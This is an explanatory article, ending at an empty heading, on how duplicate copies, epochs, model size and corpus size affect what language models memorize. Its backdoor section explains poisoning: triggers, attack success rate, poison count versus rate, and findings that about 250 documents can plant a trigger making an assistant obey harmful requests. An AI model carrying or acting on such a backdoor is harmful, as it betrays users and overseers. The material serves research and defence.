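# How data repetition and the number of epochs affect what language models memorize, from rare examples to backdoors

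## What do repetition, memorization and backdoors mean in model training?

In language models, memorization means retaining particular training examples in addition to the general patterns that many examples share. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Some passages occur in the corpus once, while a famous speech or a standard software licence may occur thousands of times, and this difference strongly affects what the model retains. Memorization matters for privacy and copyright because models sometimes reproduce personal details or copyrighted prose word for word. It also matters for security because an outsider who gets a small amount of text into the corpus may be able to plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor.

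### How training uses text

Models process text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined a corpus in which 50 tokens came to about 25 words. Training changes the numbers inside the network, called parameters. A large model has billions of them.

Training proceeds in gradient steps. In each step, the training program draws a batch of text and computes the probability that the current network gives to each actual next token. Low probabilities produce a high loss, the measure of error. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. One document contributes only a small part of one such shift. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of openly released models, gives batch sizes of 4 million tokens for the 7-billion-parameter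 model and 8 million for the 32-billion-parameter model. A 1,000-token document therefore made up one four-thousandth of a batch for the smaller model.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then turns the network into a usable assistant by continuing the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with helpful answers or with refusals. An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. Large pretraining runs commonly last a single epoch, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained for one epoch on 5.93 trillion tokens, which takes well over a million steps at its batch size.

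### Copies, epochs and exposures

Even in a single epoch, a model can train on the same text more than once, because the corpus contains duplicates. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied most of the Olmo 3 corpus, contains copies of the same page from repeated visits, near-copies of one article from several sites, and boilerplate such as headers and footers. After filtering for spam, length and language, the Olmo 3 team had 38.7 billion documents, 67% of which were exact duplicates. Removing these, along with near-copies and long repeated passages, left 9.7 billion.

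Even a deduplicated corpus usually keeps some copies, because each method removes only the kinds of copies it is designed to find. SlimPajama, a public corpus, had already been deduplicated at the document level when *The mosaic memory of large language models* examined its shorter sequences. A sequence with 1,000 exact duplicates had, on average, another 3,000 near-duplicates that differed from it in about a tenth of their tokens. Merging corpora also brings copies back. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several public collections, three of them derived from Common Crawl, and removed 11.6% of all tokens by deduplicating within and across them.

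Some repetition is deliberate. After removing duplicates, the Olmo 3 team repeated documents that its quality classifier scored highly, using each web document at most seven times. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of copies found on the web as a rough sign of quality, and repeats duplicated web documents three to ten times, depending on how many copies each had.

Exposure is the term for one occasion on which training uses a given example. The total is a product:

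exposures = copies in the dataset × epochs

If a dataset contains 4 copies of a document and a model trains on it for 4 epochs, the model has 16 exposures to one distinct text. Sixteen different documents that each occur once in a single epoch also add up to 16 exposures, but to 16 distinct texts. A web page that the Olmo 3 recipe repeats seven times has seven exposures within what the developers correctly call one epoch. The formula treats copies and epochs as interchangeable by convention, but experiments are needed to show whether they have the same effect on a model. Near-copies make the count less definite, because someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

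Older papers use "exposure" in an unrelated sense. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes it as a score for a planted secret, such as a random number. The score rises as the model ranks the secret higher among similar alternatives.

### Measures of memorization

The standard measure of memorization is extractability. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with *k* tokens that directly precede it somewhere in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context (their example counts words instead of tokens for simplicity).

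In these experiments, the model had to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The test sequences came from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of them when given a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. A claim that a text is extractable is therefore incomplete without the prefix length.

A model can also complete a text exactly because the text is predictable. Any competent model will continue a series of numbers, even one that was not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had a different training corpus. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the texts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calibrated this check by matching 5,000 Wikipedia passages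 from the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model with 5,000 passages from entries that postdate that data. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictability. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes an exact match on a long continuation much stronger evidence of memorization.

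Counterfactual memorization asks how much better a model does on an example because that example was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as a difference between two expected scores:

mem(*x*) = E[score on *x*, when training includes *x*] − E[score on *x*, when training leaves *x* out]

The score is the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly, and E is the average over many training runs on random subsets of the corpus. If models that trained on a document predict 90% of its tokens and the other models predict 30%, the document's counterfactual memorization is 0.6. This measure isolates the effect of training on the document, but it requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents,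 which would be impractical with a model of commercial size.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. Hayes and colleagues ran a strong attack that compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, only some of which trained on that text. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the target model's training set.

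These measures often give different results for the same text. If a website reuses a template for thousands of near-identical pages, a model may well complete it word for word, so the template can count as memorized by extraction. But its counterfactual score will be close to zero, because removing one page leaves all the others. Zhang and colleagues found that formulaic news items about stock options scored about 0.04, while a one-off notice in capital letters scored 0.65. Among some 38,000 news documents with near-copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Sampling explains much of this effect. If a document has 15 near-copies and each training run draws a random quarter of the corpus, the chance that a run omits all 15 is 0.75^15, or a little over 1%, so nearly every model trained without the document has still trained on a near-copy.

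Training on a rare text can leave a statistical trace that reveals the text's membership in the training data but is far too faint for the model to recite it. Hayes and colleagues tested a model with 140 million parameters, trained for one epoch, and took the 1,000 texts that their attack flagged most confidently as members. Of these, 713 were members, where random guessing would have found about 500. None of the 713 was extractable with any meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) states that extraction implies membership, but not the reverse.

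A model can memorize much more of a book than it is likely to reproduce verbatim, even over many attempts. Cooper and colleagues computed the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared the results with those for a newer novel by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. Much of the earlier literature uses the simpler fixed-prefix test, so its percentages are not directly comparable with these.

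*TRAP* (2026) treats each measure as a comparison between the probability a model gives to a text and some reference. The measures differ mainly in the choice of reference. For counterfactual memorization, the reference is the probability given by a model trained the same way but without the text, which is the ideal comparison but seldom practical.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a string of characters or a circumstance. Someone plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. These examples pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with different backdoors. One was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the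 trigger, and another was meant to make a fine-tuned assistant comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

A backdoor works well if it has both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it behaves normally. If a model switches to German on 90 of 100 triggered prompts and stays in English on 99 of 100 clean ones, its attack success rate is 90% and its clean accuracy is 99%. Both measures are necessary because a model that always answers in German has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor, since it also answers in German without the trigger. Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resemble the trigger, to check that the behaviour depends on the trigger itself.

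The amount of poison can also be measured in two ways, and much of the debate about backdoors is over which one matters. The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. If 100 documents in a corpus of 1 million are poisoned, the count is 100 and the rate is 0.01%. Adding 9 million clean documents leaves the count at 100 but lowers the rate to 0.001%, so an attacker who needed the original rate would have to plant 1,000 documents. Adding clean data while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed is called dilution. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Souly and colleagues challenged that assumption when they found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

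The number of exposures is different from the number of poisoned examples. Training on 100 poisoned examples for four epochs produces 400 exposures, the same number as training on 400 distinct poisoned examples for one epoch.

### Why corpora grow with models

Count and rate come apart in practice because developers of larger models generally use more data. The usual reference point is a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how best to divide a fixed budget of computation between a bigger model and a longer training run, and trained more than 400 models to find out. One of their three methods fitted the final loss *L* to a formula in the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

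L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when the two terms are in balance. According to all three methods, model size and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so doubling one means roughly doubling the other. Their estimates of the best amount of training data are 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion.

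Under this rule, a fixed set of planted documents makes up a smaller share of the training data as the model grows. One hundred documents of 1,000 tokens each make up 0.0005% of a 20-billion-token corpus and 0.00005% of a 200-billion-token one. An experiment that follows the rule therefore changes both the model's capacity and the share of any fixed group of examples at the same time.

Every run behind the rule used less than one epoch of data, so the rule does not cover repeated text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, reports that other groups also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models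 for Statisticians* (2025) cites models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on nearly 850 tokens per parameter. A fixed group of documents makes up an even smaller share of such corpora.

### Text, fact and behaviour

Extraction tests and attack success rates measure the retention of different things. Extraction tests measure whether the model can reproduce an exact sequence of words.

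A model can remember a fact without remembering the wording of any page that taught it. Neel and Chang use the capital of Rhode Island, Providence, as an example of a fact a model should retain. The suitable test for a fact is a question worded differently from the training text. A model might also disclose a private person's address while being unable to recite the page it came from. Zhang and colleagues borrow psychology's distinction between semantic memory, for general knowledge, and episodic memory, for specific events, and would like models to have only the first.

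A rule of behaviour, such as "refuse requests of this sort" or "switch to German after the trigger", connects a kind of prompt with a kind of response. A model has learned the rule only if it applies it to prompts that were not in the training data. When Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish-producing backdoor, they attached the trigger to openings of documents held out of training, so the model could not succeed by reciting a poisoned example. A model could in principle follow a rule without being able to reproduce any of the examples it was trained on, or reproduce an example but fail to apply the rule to other prompts. The number of distinct examples may matter more for learning a rule than for memorizing verbatim text, because different examples of a rule vary in almost everything except the rule, while repeated exposures to one document have the same wording each time.

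## How does memorization grow with copies, model size and corpus size?

Language models memorize more text verbatim when the text has more copies and when the model is larger. They memorize less when the same copies are part of a larger corpus. By 2020 researchers had preliminary evidence about the effects of copies and model size, but they had not measured memorization across a whole training set. An attack on GPT-2 that year recovered about 600 training examples from a 40-gigabyte corpus, but it did not measure how common memorization is.

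### The log-linear curves of 2022

Carlini and colleagues measured extraction systematically in the four GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages and code. A random sample of 50,000 sequences from the Pile would contain almost no heavily duplicated ones, so the team sorted sequences into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each band. They repeated this for ten lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave roughly 500,000 test sequences.

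The extractable share rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of copies. This relationship is called log-linear:

extractable share ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(copies)

Each tenfold increase in copies adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 therefore adds as much as going from 10 to 100, but takes 900 extra copies instead of 90. Sequences with only a few copies were rarely extractable. Given a prompt of 150 tokens, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of the sequences that had 100 copies.

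Memorization also grew log-linearly with model size and prompt length. Carlini and colleagues state a slope only for model size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised memorization by 19 percentage points, which works out to about 6 points per doubling. The line fits almost perfectly, but it is based on only four models.

These percentages greatly overstate how much of the corpus is extractable because the sample contains extra duplicates. When the team drew 1,000-token sequences uniformly at random, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%. The largest GPT-2 model, which had not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. The team estimated from these tests that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

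### Less tidy replications

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other model families. Larger models memorized more in every family, but the relationship between the number of copies and memorization was less regular.

One replication used T5, a family of models that learn by restoring tokens deleted at random from a passage. The researchers counted a sequence as memorized if the model restored every missing token. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, about a fifteenth of the rate for the similarly sized GPT-Neo model. Memorization did not always increase with copies, since T5 memorized at least 6.2% of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. The researchers found that the less duplicated group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

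Another replication used models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and others trained on deduplicated versions of it. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without exact repeats memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. Deduplication made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies. Sequences with at least 408 copies in the original were the most extractable, even from the models trained on deduplicated data. The researchers suspect that near-copies survived deduplication, as they did in SlimPajama.

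The last replication tested the OPT family, which was trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. Memorization still grew with model size, but the OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Either careful curation works very well or small changes in the corpus greatly alter what a model memorizes, and the team could not tell which without OPT's training data. The 19-point slope comes from one model family trained on one corpus, so it cannot be used to predict a different model's memorization rate from its size.

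### Why generation rises much faster than extraction

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) reported a much steeper effect of copies in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared in model output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. This seems to conflict with a log-linear curve, on which each further copy matters less.

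The two studies measured different things. Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the true beginning of each sequence, which it either completed or did not, so their result is a share between 0 and 100%. Kandpal and colleagues let models generate text without such a prompt and counted how often training sequences turned up. This rate can vary by many orders of magnitude, so they plotted it with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a plot, a straight line represents a power law:

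generation rate ∝ copies^*k*

If a model generated every text as often as it occurs in the training data, *k* would be 1, and ten times the copies would give ten times the output. A *k* of 3 means that ten times the copies give 1,000 times the output.

An invented example shows how both results can hold for the same passage. Suppose that increasing the copies of a 50-token passage from 1 to 10 makes the model ten times as likely to begin it, and raises the probability of each correct next token from 80% to 88%. The chance of finishing the passage, once begun, rises from 0.80^50, about 1 in 70,000, to 0.88^50, about 1 in 600, which is a 117-fold increase. Because the model also begins the passage ten times as often, it generates the whole passage about 1,170 times as often. The extraction test gives the same result in both cases, because a token with a probability above 50% is always the most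 probable one, so greedy decoding completes the passage correctly with either 1 copy or 10.

The relevant measure of privacy risk depends on whether the person prompting the model already has the beginning of a text. If they do, extraction rates describe what they could obtain. Generation rates indicate how often the text might surface by accident or in an attack by someone who does not know how it begins.

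### Random insertion in the Hubble models

All of these studies relied on copies already on the web, where texts with many copies differ from texts with few. Licences and cookie notices have thousands of copies but are also formulaic, so if a model completes a licence perfectly, the cause could be the copies or the simple wording. The blank sequences in the T5 replication had the same problem.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) collected book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and questions from standard AI tests. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some of the smaller collections used only powers of 16) and inserted the copies between ordinary documents in a web corpus. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in style, length and difficulty, so a large difference in memorization between them must come from the number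 of copies. The texts with zero copies act as a control group within the same model. The team also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, because unnoticed copies would have made the counts wrong.

The core of the suite is eight models, one for each combination of two model sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two kinds of data (with or without the inserted texts). Earlier controlled experiments had mostly used much smaller models. The inserted copies came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Because one training run tested many kinds of text at once, the team trained three more models, each with only one category of inserted text, to check whether the categories interfered with each other. These models gave matching results.

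Random assignment failed for one test set because many of its items share the same opening sentence. Some items with zero copies were nearly identical to items with 16 copies. The models answered more than half of the zero-copy items correctly, while models trained without the inserted texts scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues judged the set unusable for studying the effect of corpus size.

### Results by copy count and model size

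The most detailed figures come from a simple membership test on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that was never inserted. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the loss separates the two groups perfectly.

| Text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
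|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions (MMLU) | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
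| Test questions (MMLU) | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no effect on this test. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 to 0.54 on texts with one copy. The matching model that never trained on them scored 0.49 to 0.52, which gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Scores rose steeply between 4 and 64 copies, and by 256 copies both models trained on the texts separated the groups almost perfectly.

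The larger model, which had eight times as many parameters, needed fewer copies to reach the same score. With 16 copies, it did about as well on book passages and biographies as the smaller model did with 64, and clearly better on test questions.

The number of copies needed to memorize a text depends on how memorization is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage detectably lowered its loss, but the model only began to reproduce a 100-token continuation exactly at 16 copies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on three test sets rose after a single copy. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the standard extraction test, which requires an exact match over 32 tokens, gives a robust definition of verbatim memorization.

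### Results by corpus size

Both Hubble corpora contained the same number of copies of each inserted text, so each text's share of the 500-billion-token corpus was one-fifth of its share of the smaller one. In the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization rose more slowly with copies in the larger corpus on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend dilution to reduce it.

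Two corpus sizes show the direction of the effect, but they are weak evidence that only relative frequency matters, which would mean that a text in the larger corpus needs exactly five times as many copies to be memorized equally well. The larger corpus also means a longer training run, with about 238,500 gradient steps instead of 48,000. A text with 256 copies therefore comes up about once every 930 steps instead of once every 190, which leaves more time for other text to overwrite it. Forgetting probably explains much of the dilution effect, since in separate runs a model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training.

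Model size and corpus size therefore have opposite effects on memorization, and developers usually increase both together. The 19-point slope for model size comes from the four GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the same corpus, so it probably overstates how fast memorization grows when the corpus grows along with the model.

### How the training objective changes the curve

The shape of the repetition curve also depends on what the model learns to predict. In standard training, the model predicts each token from those before it. In fill-in-the-middle training, developers cut a document at two random points and move the middle section to the end, with special markers at the joins. The model still predicts one token at a time, but when it reaches the middle section it already has the text from both sides. Developers use this method to build models that can insert code into an existing file.

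Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) compared the two methods in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each on the same data. About 5% of the roughly 103 billion training tokens came from book excerpts, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. Each of the 12 repetition levels had 2,810 excerpts, and the levels were balanced for how predictable the excerpts were to a model that had not trained on them. In the fill-in-the-middle corpus, each copy of an excerpt was cut at different points. The two models did almost equally well on standard language tasks, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the results.

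The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 spans, 3,279 (1%) were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model.

In the left-to-right model, extraction grew roughly logarithmically with the number of copies, rising quickly at first and then flattening. In the fill-in-the-middle model, extraction started lower but grew roughly linearly, and by 128 repetitions it was higher than in the left-to-right model. With longer target spans, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more repetitions to catch up.

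Von Arx and Dieudonné attribute this to the variety of the training tasks. Every left-to-right copy of an excerpt trains the model on the same task, so repetition strengthens one particular continuation. Each fill-in-the-middle copy trains it on a different task, which spreads the learning over many partial reconstructions. Exact recall therefore improves more slowly at first, but the model has more left to learn from later copies. This explanation fits another of their results. The fill-in-the-middle model was slightly better at producing text that overlapped with the original, while the left-to-right model was more often highly confident in a long exact continuation.

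The experiment stopped at 128 repetitions, and the straight line must end eventually because the share cannot exceed 100%. A pair of smaller 1-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern in overlapping text but produced too few exact matches to compare. Still, the experiment shows that log-linear growth results partly from left-to-right training on identical copies.

### Which text is easier to memorize

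Even with the number of copies held equal, some texts are much easier to memorize than others. The clearest factor is predictability. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined every sequence that the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, could complete for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They sorted these sequences into three groups:

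- Recitation covers sequences with at least 6 duplicates in the corpus, such as licences, religious texts and web page boilerplate.
- Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a series of rising numbers.
- Recollection covers everything else, meaning sequences that are neither common nor built from a template.

Among sequences with few duplicates, the memorized ones had much lower perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. Among highly duplicated sequences, memorized and unmemorized text differed little in perplexity. This suggests that enough copies can largely make up for difficult wording. However, the evidence is correlational, and memorizing a text lowers its perplexity. Rare tokens also made recollection less likely.

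Models can sometimes complete rare text because it is predictable, not because they memorized it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that when the largest GPT-Neo model completed sequences with very few copies in the training data, those sequences were mostly easy to guess. Code is especially prone to this. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters completed 1.6% of the Python functions in a set it had trained on almost word for word, while a reference model not trained on that set completed 1.2%. The reference model may have trained on near-identical code from elsewhere, so the gap could understate the effect of training on the set.

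Facts from the same document can also differ in how easily they can be recovered. The biographies inserted into the Hubble corpus listed details such as a birthplace, an occupation, an e-mail address and a long identification code. When a biography had many copies, models given only the name and nationality could pick most details from a list of candidates almost perfectly, but they chose the right occupation less than half the time. E-mail addresses were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. The models could generate the identification code when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point, but not from the name alone.

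Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how well their smaller model memorized passages from popular and little-read books, and their larger model memorized the popular ones only slightly better. The researchers had expected popularity to matter more, because the rest of the corpus probably discusses popular books more.

No one can yet combine these factors to predict reliably whether a model will memorize a particular text. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how to predict, before a large model is fully trained, which sequences it will memorize. Predictions based on smaller models or on partly trained versions of the large one have not been accurate enough.

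### Why larger models need fewer copies

The simplest explanation is that a model with more parameters has more room to store particular sequences. The GPT-Neo results are consistent with this. In one comparison, the largest model memorized 14,792 sequences, including all but 293 of the 4,812 that the smallest model memorized.

Much of the additional text that larger models memorize is rare. In the Pythia models, this rare text (recollection) made up 4.49% of memorized sequences at 70 million parameters and 11.34% at 12 billion. Template completion (reconstruction) hardly grew, because the smallest models were already almost as good at it as the largest.

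Larger models are also better at predicting language in general, which leaves less for them to memorize. To reproduce a 50-token passage exactly, a model must predict all 50 tokens correctly. If it can predict 40 of them from its general knowledge of English, it only has to learn the other 10 through repetition, while a weaker model that can predict 30 has to learn 20. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorized tokens relied only on the parts it uses for ordinary language. In that case, memorization is hard to separate from general ability, and a better language model would need less repetition to memorize a passage.

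Better prediction cannot explain the whole effect, however. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 models of increasing size on passages from the Pile, which those models had not trained on, and found no comparable growth. Increasing model size gave a large advantage only on text from the models' own training data.

Models with about the same number of parameters can also memorize different amounts. Wei and colleagues trained three models with about 1.2 billion parameters each but with 8, 16 or 32 layers, the successive stages of computation in the network. The deeper models memorized slightly more.

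In a few cases, a more capable model is less likely to reproduce a text exactly. One passage in the Pile omits the last letter of "United Kingdom". The smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced the error and so passed the extraction test, while the two largest models spelled the word correctly and failed the test.

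## Does another epoch have the same effect as another copy?

An extra epoch and an extra copy both give a text one more exposure, but an extra copy makes that text a larger share of the dataset, while an extra epoch repeats the whole dataset and leaves every text's share the same. The evidence suggests that extra copies increase a model's tendency to reproduce a text more than extra epochs do, although most experiments have varied only one of the two.

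Repetition also affects a model's general ability, but the results seem to conflict. Repeating a small part of the pretraining data can do serious harm, while repeating all of it a few times does almost none, and repeating a small fine-tuning set more than a hundred times can help.

### Spacing, timing and the rest of the data

Suppose a document occurs once in a corpus of 1 billion tokens. If developers add three copies and train for one epoch, the model trains on the document four times, at intervals of about 250 million tokens on average. If they instead train for four epochs without adding copies, the model also trains on it four times, but the intervals average about 1 billion tokens and training takes four times as long. The spacing is also more even, because the document comes up exactly once per epoch, while randomly placed copies can fall close together.

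A fairer comparison keeps the length of training the same. One model could train for four epochs on the billion-token corpus, and another for a single epoch on a 4-billion-token corpus that contains four copies of the document. Both would train on the document four times over 4 billion tokens. But the four-epoch model would also train on the rest of its corpus four times, while the single-epoch model would train on new text between copies of the document.

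How well a model memorizes a text can depend on how often other texts are repeated. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite emails and planted invented records in the training data, each with a four-digit code. They checked how highly the model ranked each record's true code among all 10,000 possible codes. In runs that mixed records appearing 2 to 64 times, the codes that appeared twice ranked well above chance, but when every record appeared only twice, the codes ranked no better than chance. The other records must therefore have made the difference. The mixed runs also contained more planted records in total, which may have taught the model to associate emails of this kind with a code.

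When a text appears in training also affects how strongly the model memorizes it. Wei and colleagues inserted texts during only part of a training run and tested the model every 2,000 steps. For texts with 256 copies, memorization rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined. The model memorized texts inserted late in training more strongly than texts inserted early. In the email experiments, a few appearances very late in training could outweigh many more earlier ones. Multiple epochs limit this fading because every text appears again in the final epoch. With four epochs, a text's last exposure always falls in the last quarter of training, whereas in a single epoch all of its copies could come early.

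### Memorization over successive epochs

Zhang and colleagues trained their small models for 60 epochs, and counterfactual memorization grew throughout. Scores rose consistently for about 59% of news documents and fell significantly for none. Still, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2, so most were only weakly memorized by this measure even after 60 exposures. After around epoch 5, further epochs increased memorization but lowered accuracy on held-out text.

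Extra epochs do not lower this score as near-copies do, since a document that is missing from the dataset is missing in every epoch.

*Extra epochs also make a model generate training text more often.* *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* reports that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often a model with 117 million parameters generated training sequences. The increase was about the same whether a sequence had few copies or many. If each doubling has the same effect, ten times as many epochs would raise the rate about 38-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for ten times as many copies.

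Part of this gap arises because doubling a text's copies doubles its share of the data, while doubling the epochs leaves its share unchanged. The larger share alone would double how often a model generates the text. Under the power law for copies, doubling them raises the generation rate eightfold. Dividing by two to remove the effect of the larger share leaves a factor of four, fairly close to the factor of three for epochs. This comparison is rough because the researchers had not assigned the copies at random.

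### The 70B and 405B experiment

Much larger models can memorize text in a few passes. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on long Wikipedia articles. They randomly sorted the articles into four groups of 200, trained the models on three groups for one, four and six passes respectively, and kept the fourth as a control. They then gave each model the beginning of an article and counted the article as memorized if the model produced the last 50 tokens of the training sequence exactly.

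After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had memorized 47% and 67%. Models of this size memorized about 5% of the articles after a single pass, which Singh and colleagues call "catastrophic memorization". If very large models can memorize text in one pass, even perfect deduplication would not fully prevent memorization.

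The passes in this experiment resembled duplicates more than ordinary epochs. The team mixed all three groups with other training text over just 50 gradient steps, so an article with six passes came up about once every eight steps. The test followed immediately, so the models had little time to forget. They had probably already trained on the articles, since Llama 3.1's original training data included Wikipedia. The 5% figure therefore shows what one *additional* pass can do, and a first exposure to an unfamiliar text might have less effect.

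The jump between 13 and 70 billion parameters may also look more abrupt than the underlying change, because an exact match requires 50 correct tokens in a row. If errors were independent, a model with 90% token accuracy would complete about 0.5% of the passages, while one with 98.5% accuracy would complete 47%.

The 405-billion-parameter model could already complete more than 10% of the control articles, far more than any smaller model could, yet it memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training settings are the cause, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the parameters. They used the same settings for every model, and a model this large probably needs different ones. They also ran the 405-billion-parameter experiment only once, but ran three trials for the 70-billion-parameter models. The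 result is therefore weak evidence that memorization slows at very large sizes.

The number of passes matters only if the model has to learn to predict the text. When the team repeated the experiment with goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss, memorization fell to about the level of the control articles. The model was not trained to predict the omitted tokens, so it had to guess them. Schwarzschild and colleagues found something similar with their planted codes. When the code also appeared in the user's message, the model could copy it during training, and it often failed to recall the code later even after many repetitions.

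### Repeating a small part of the pretraining data

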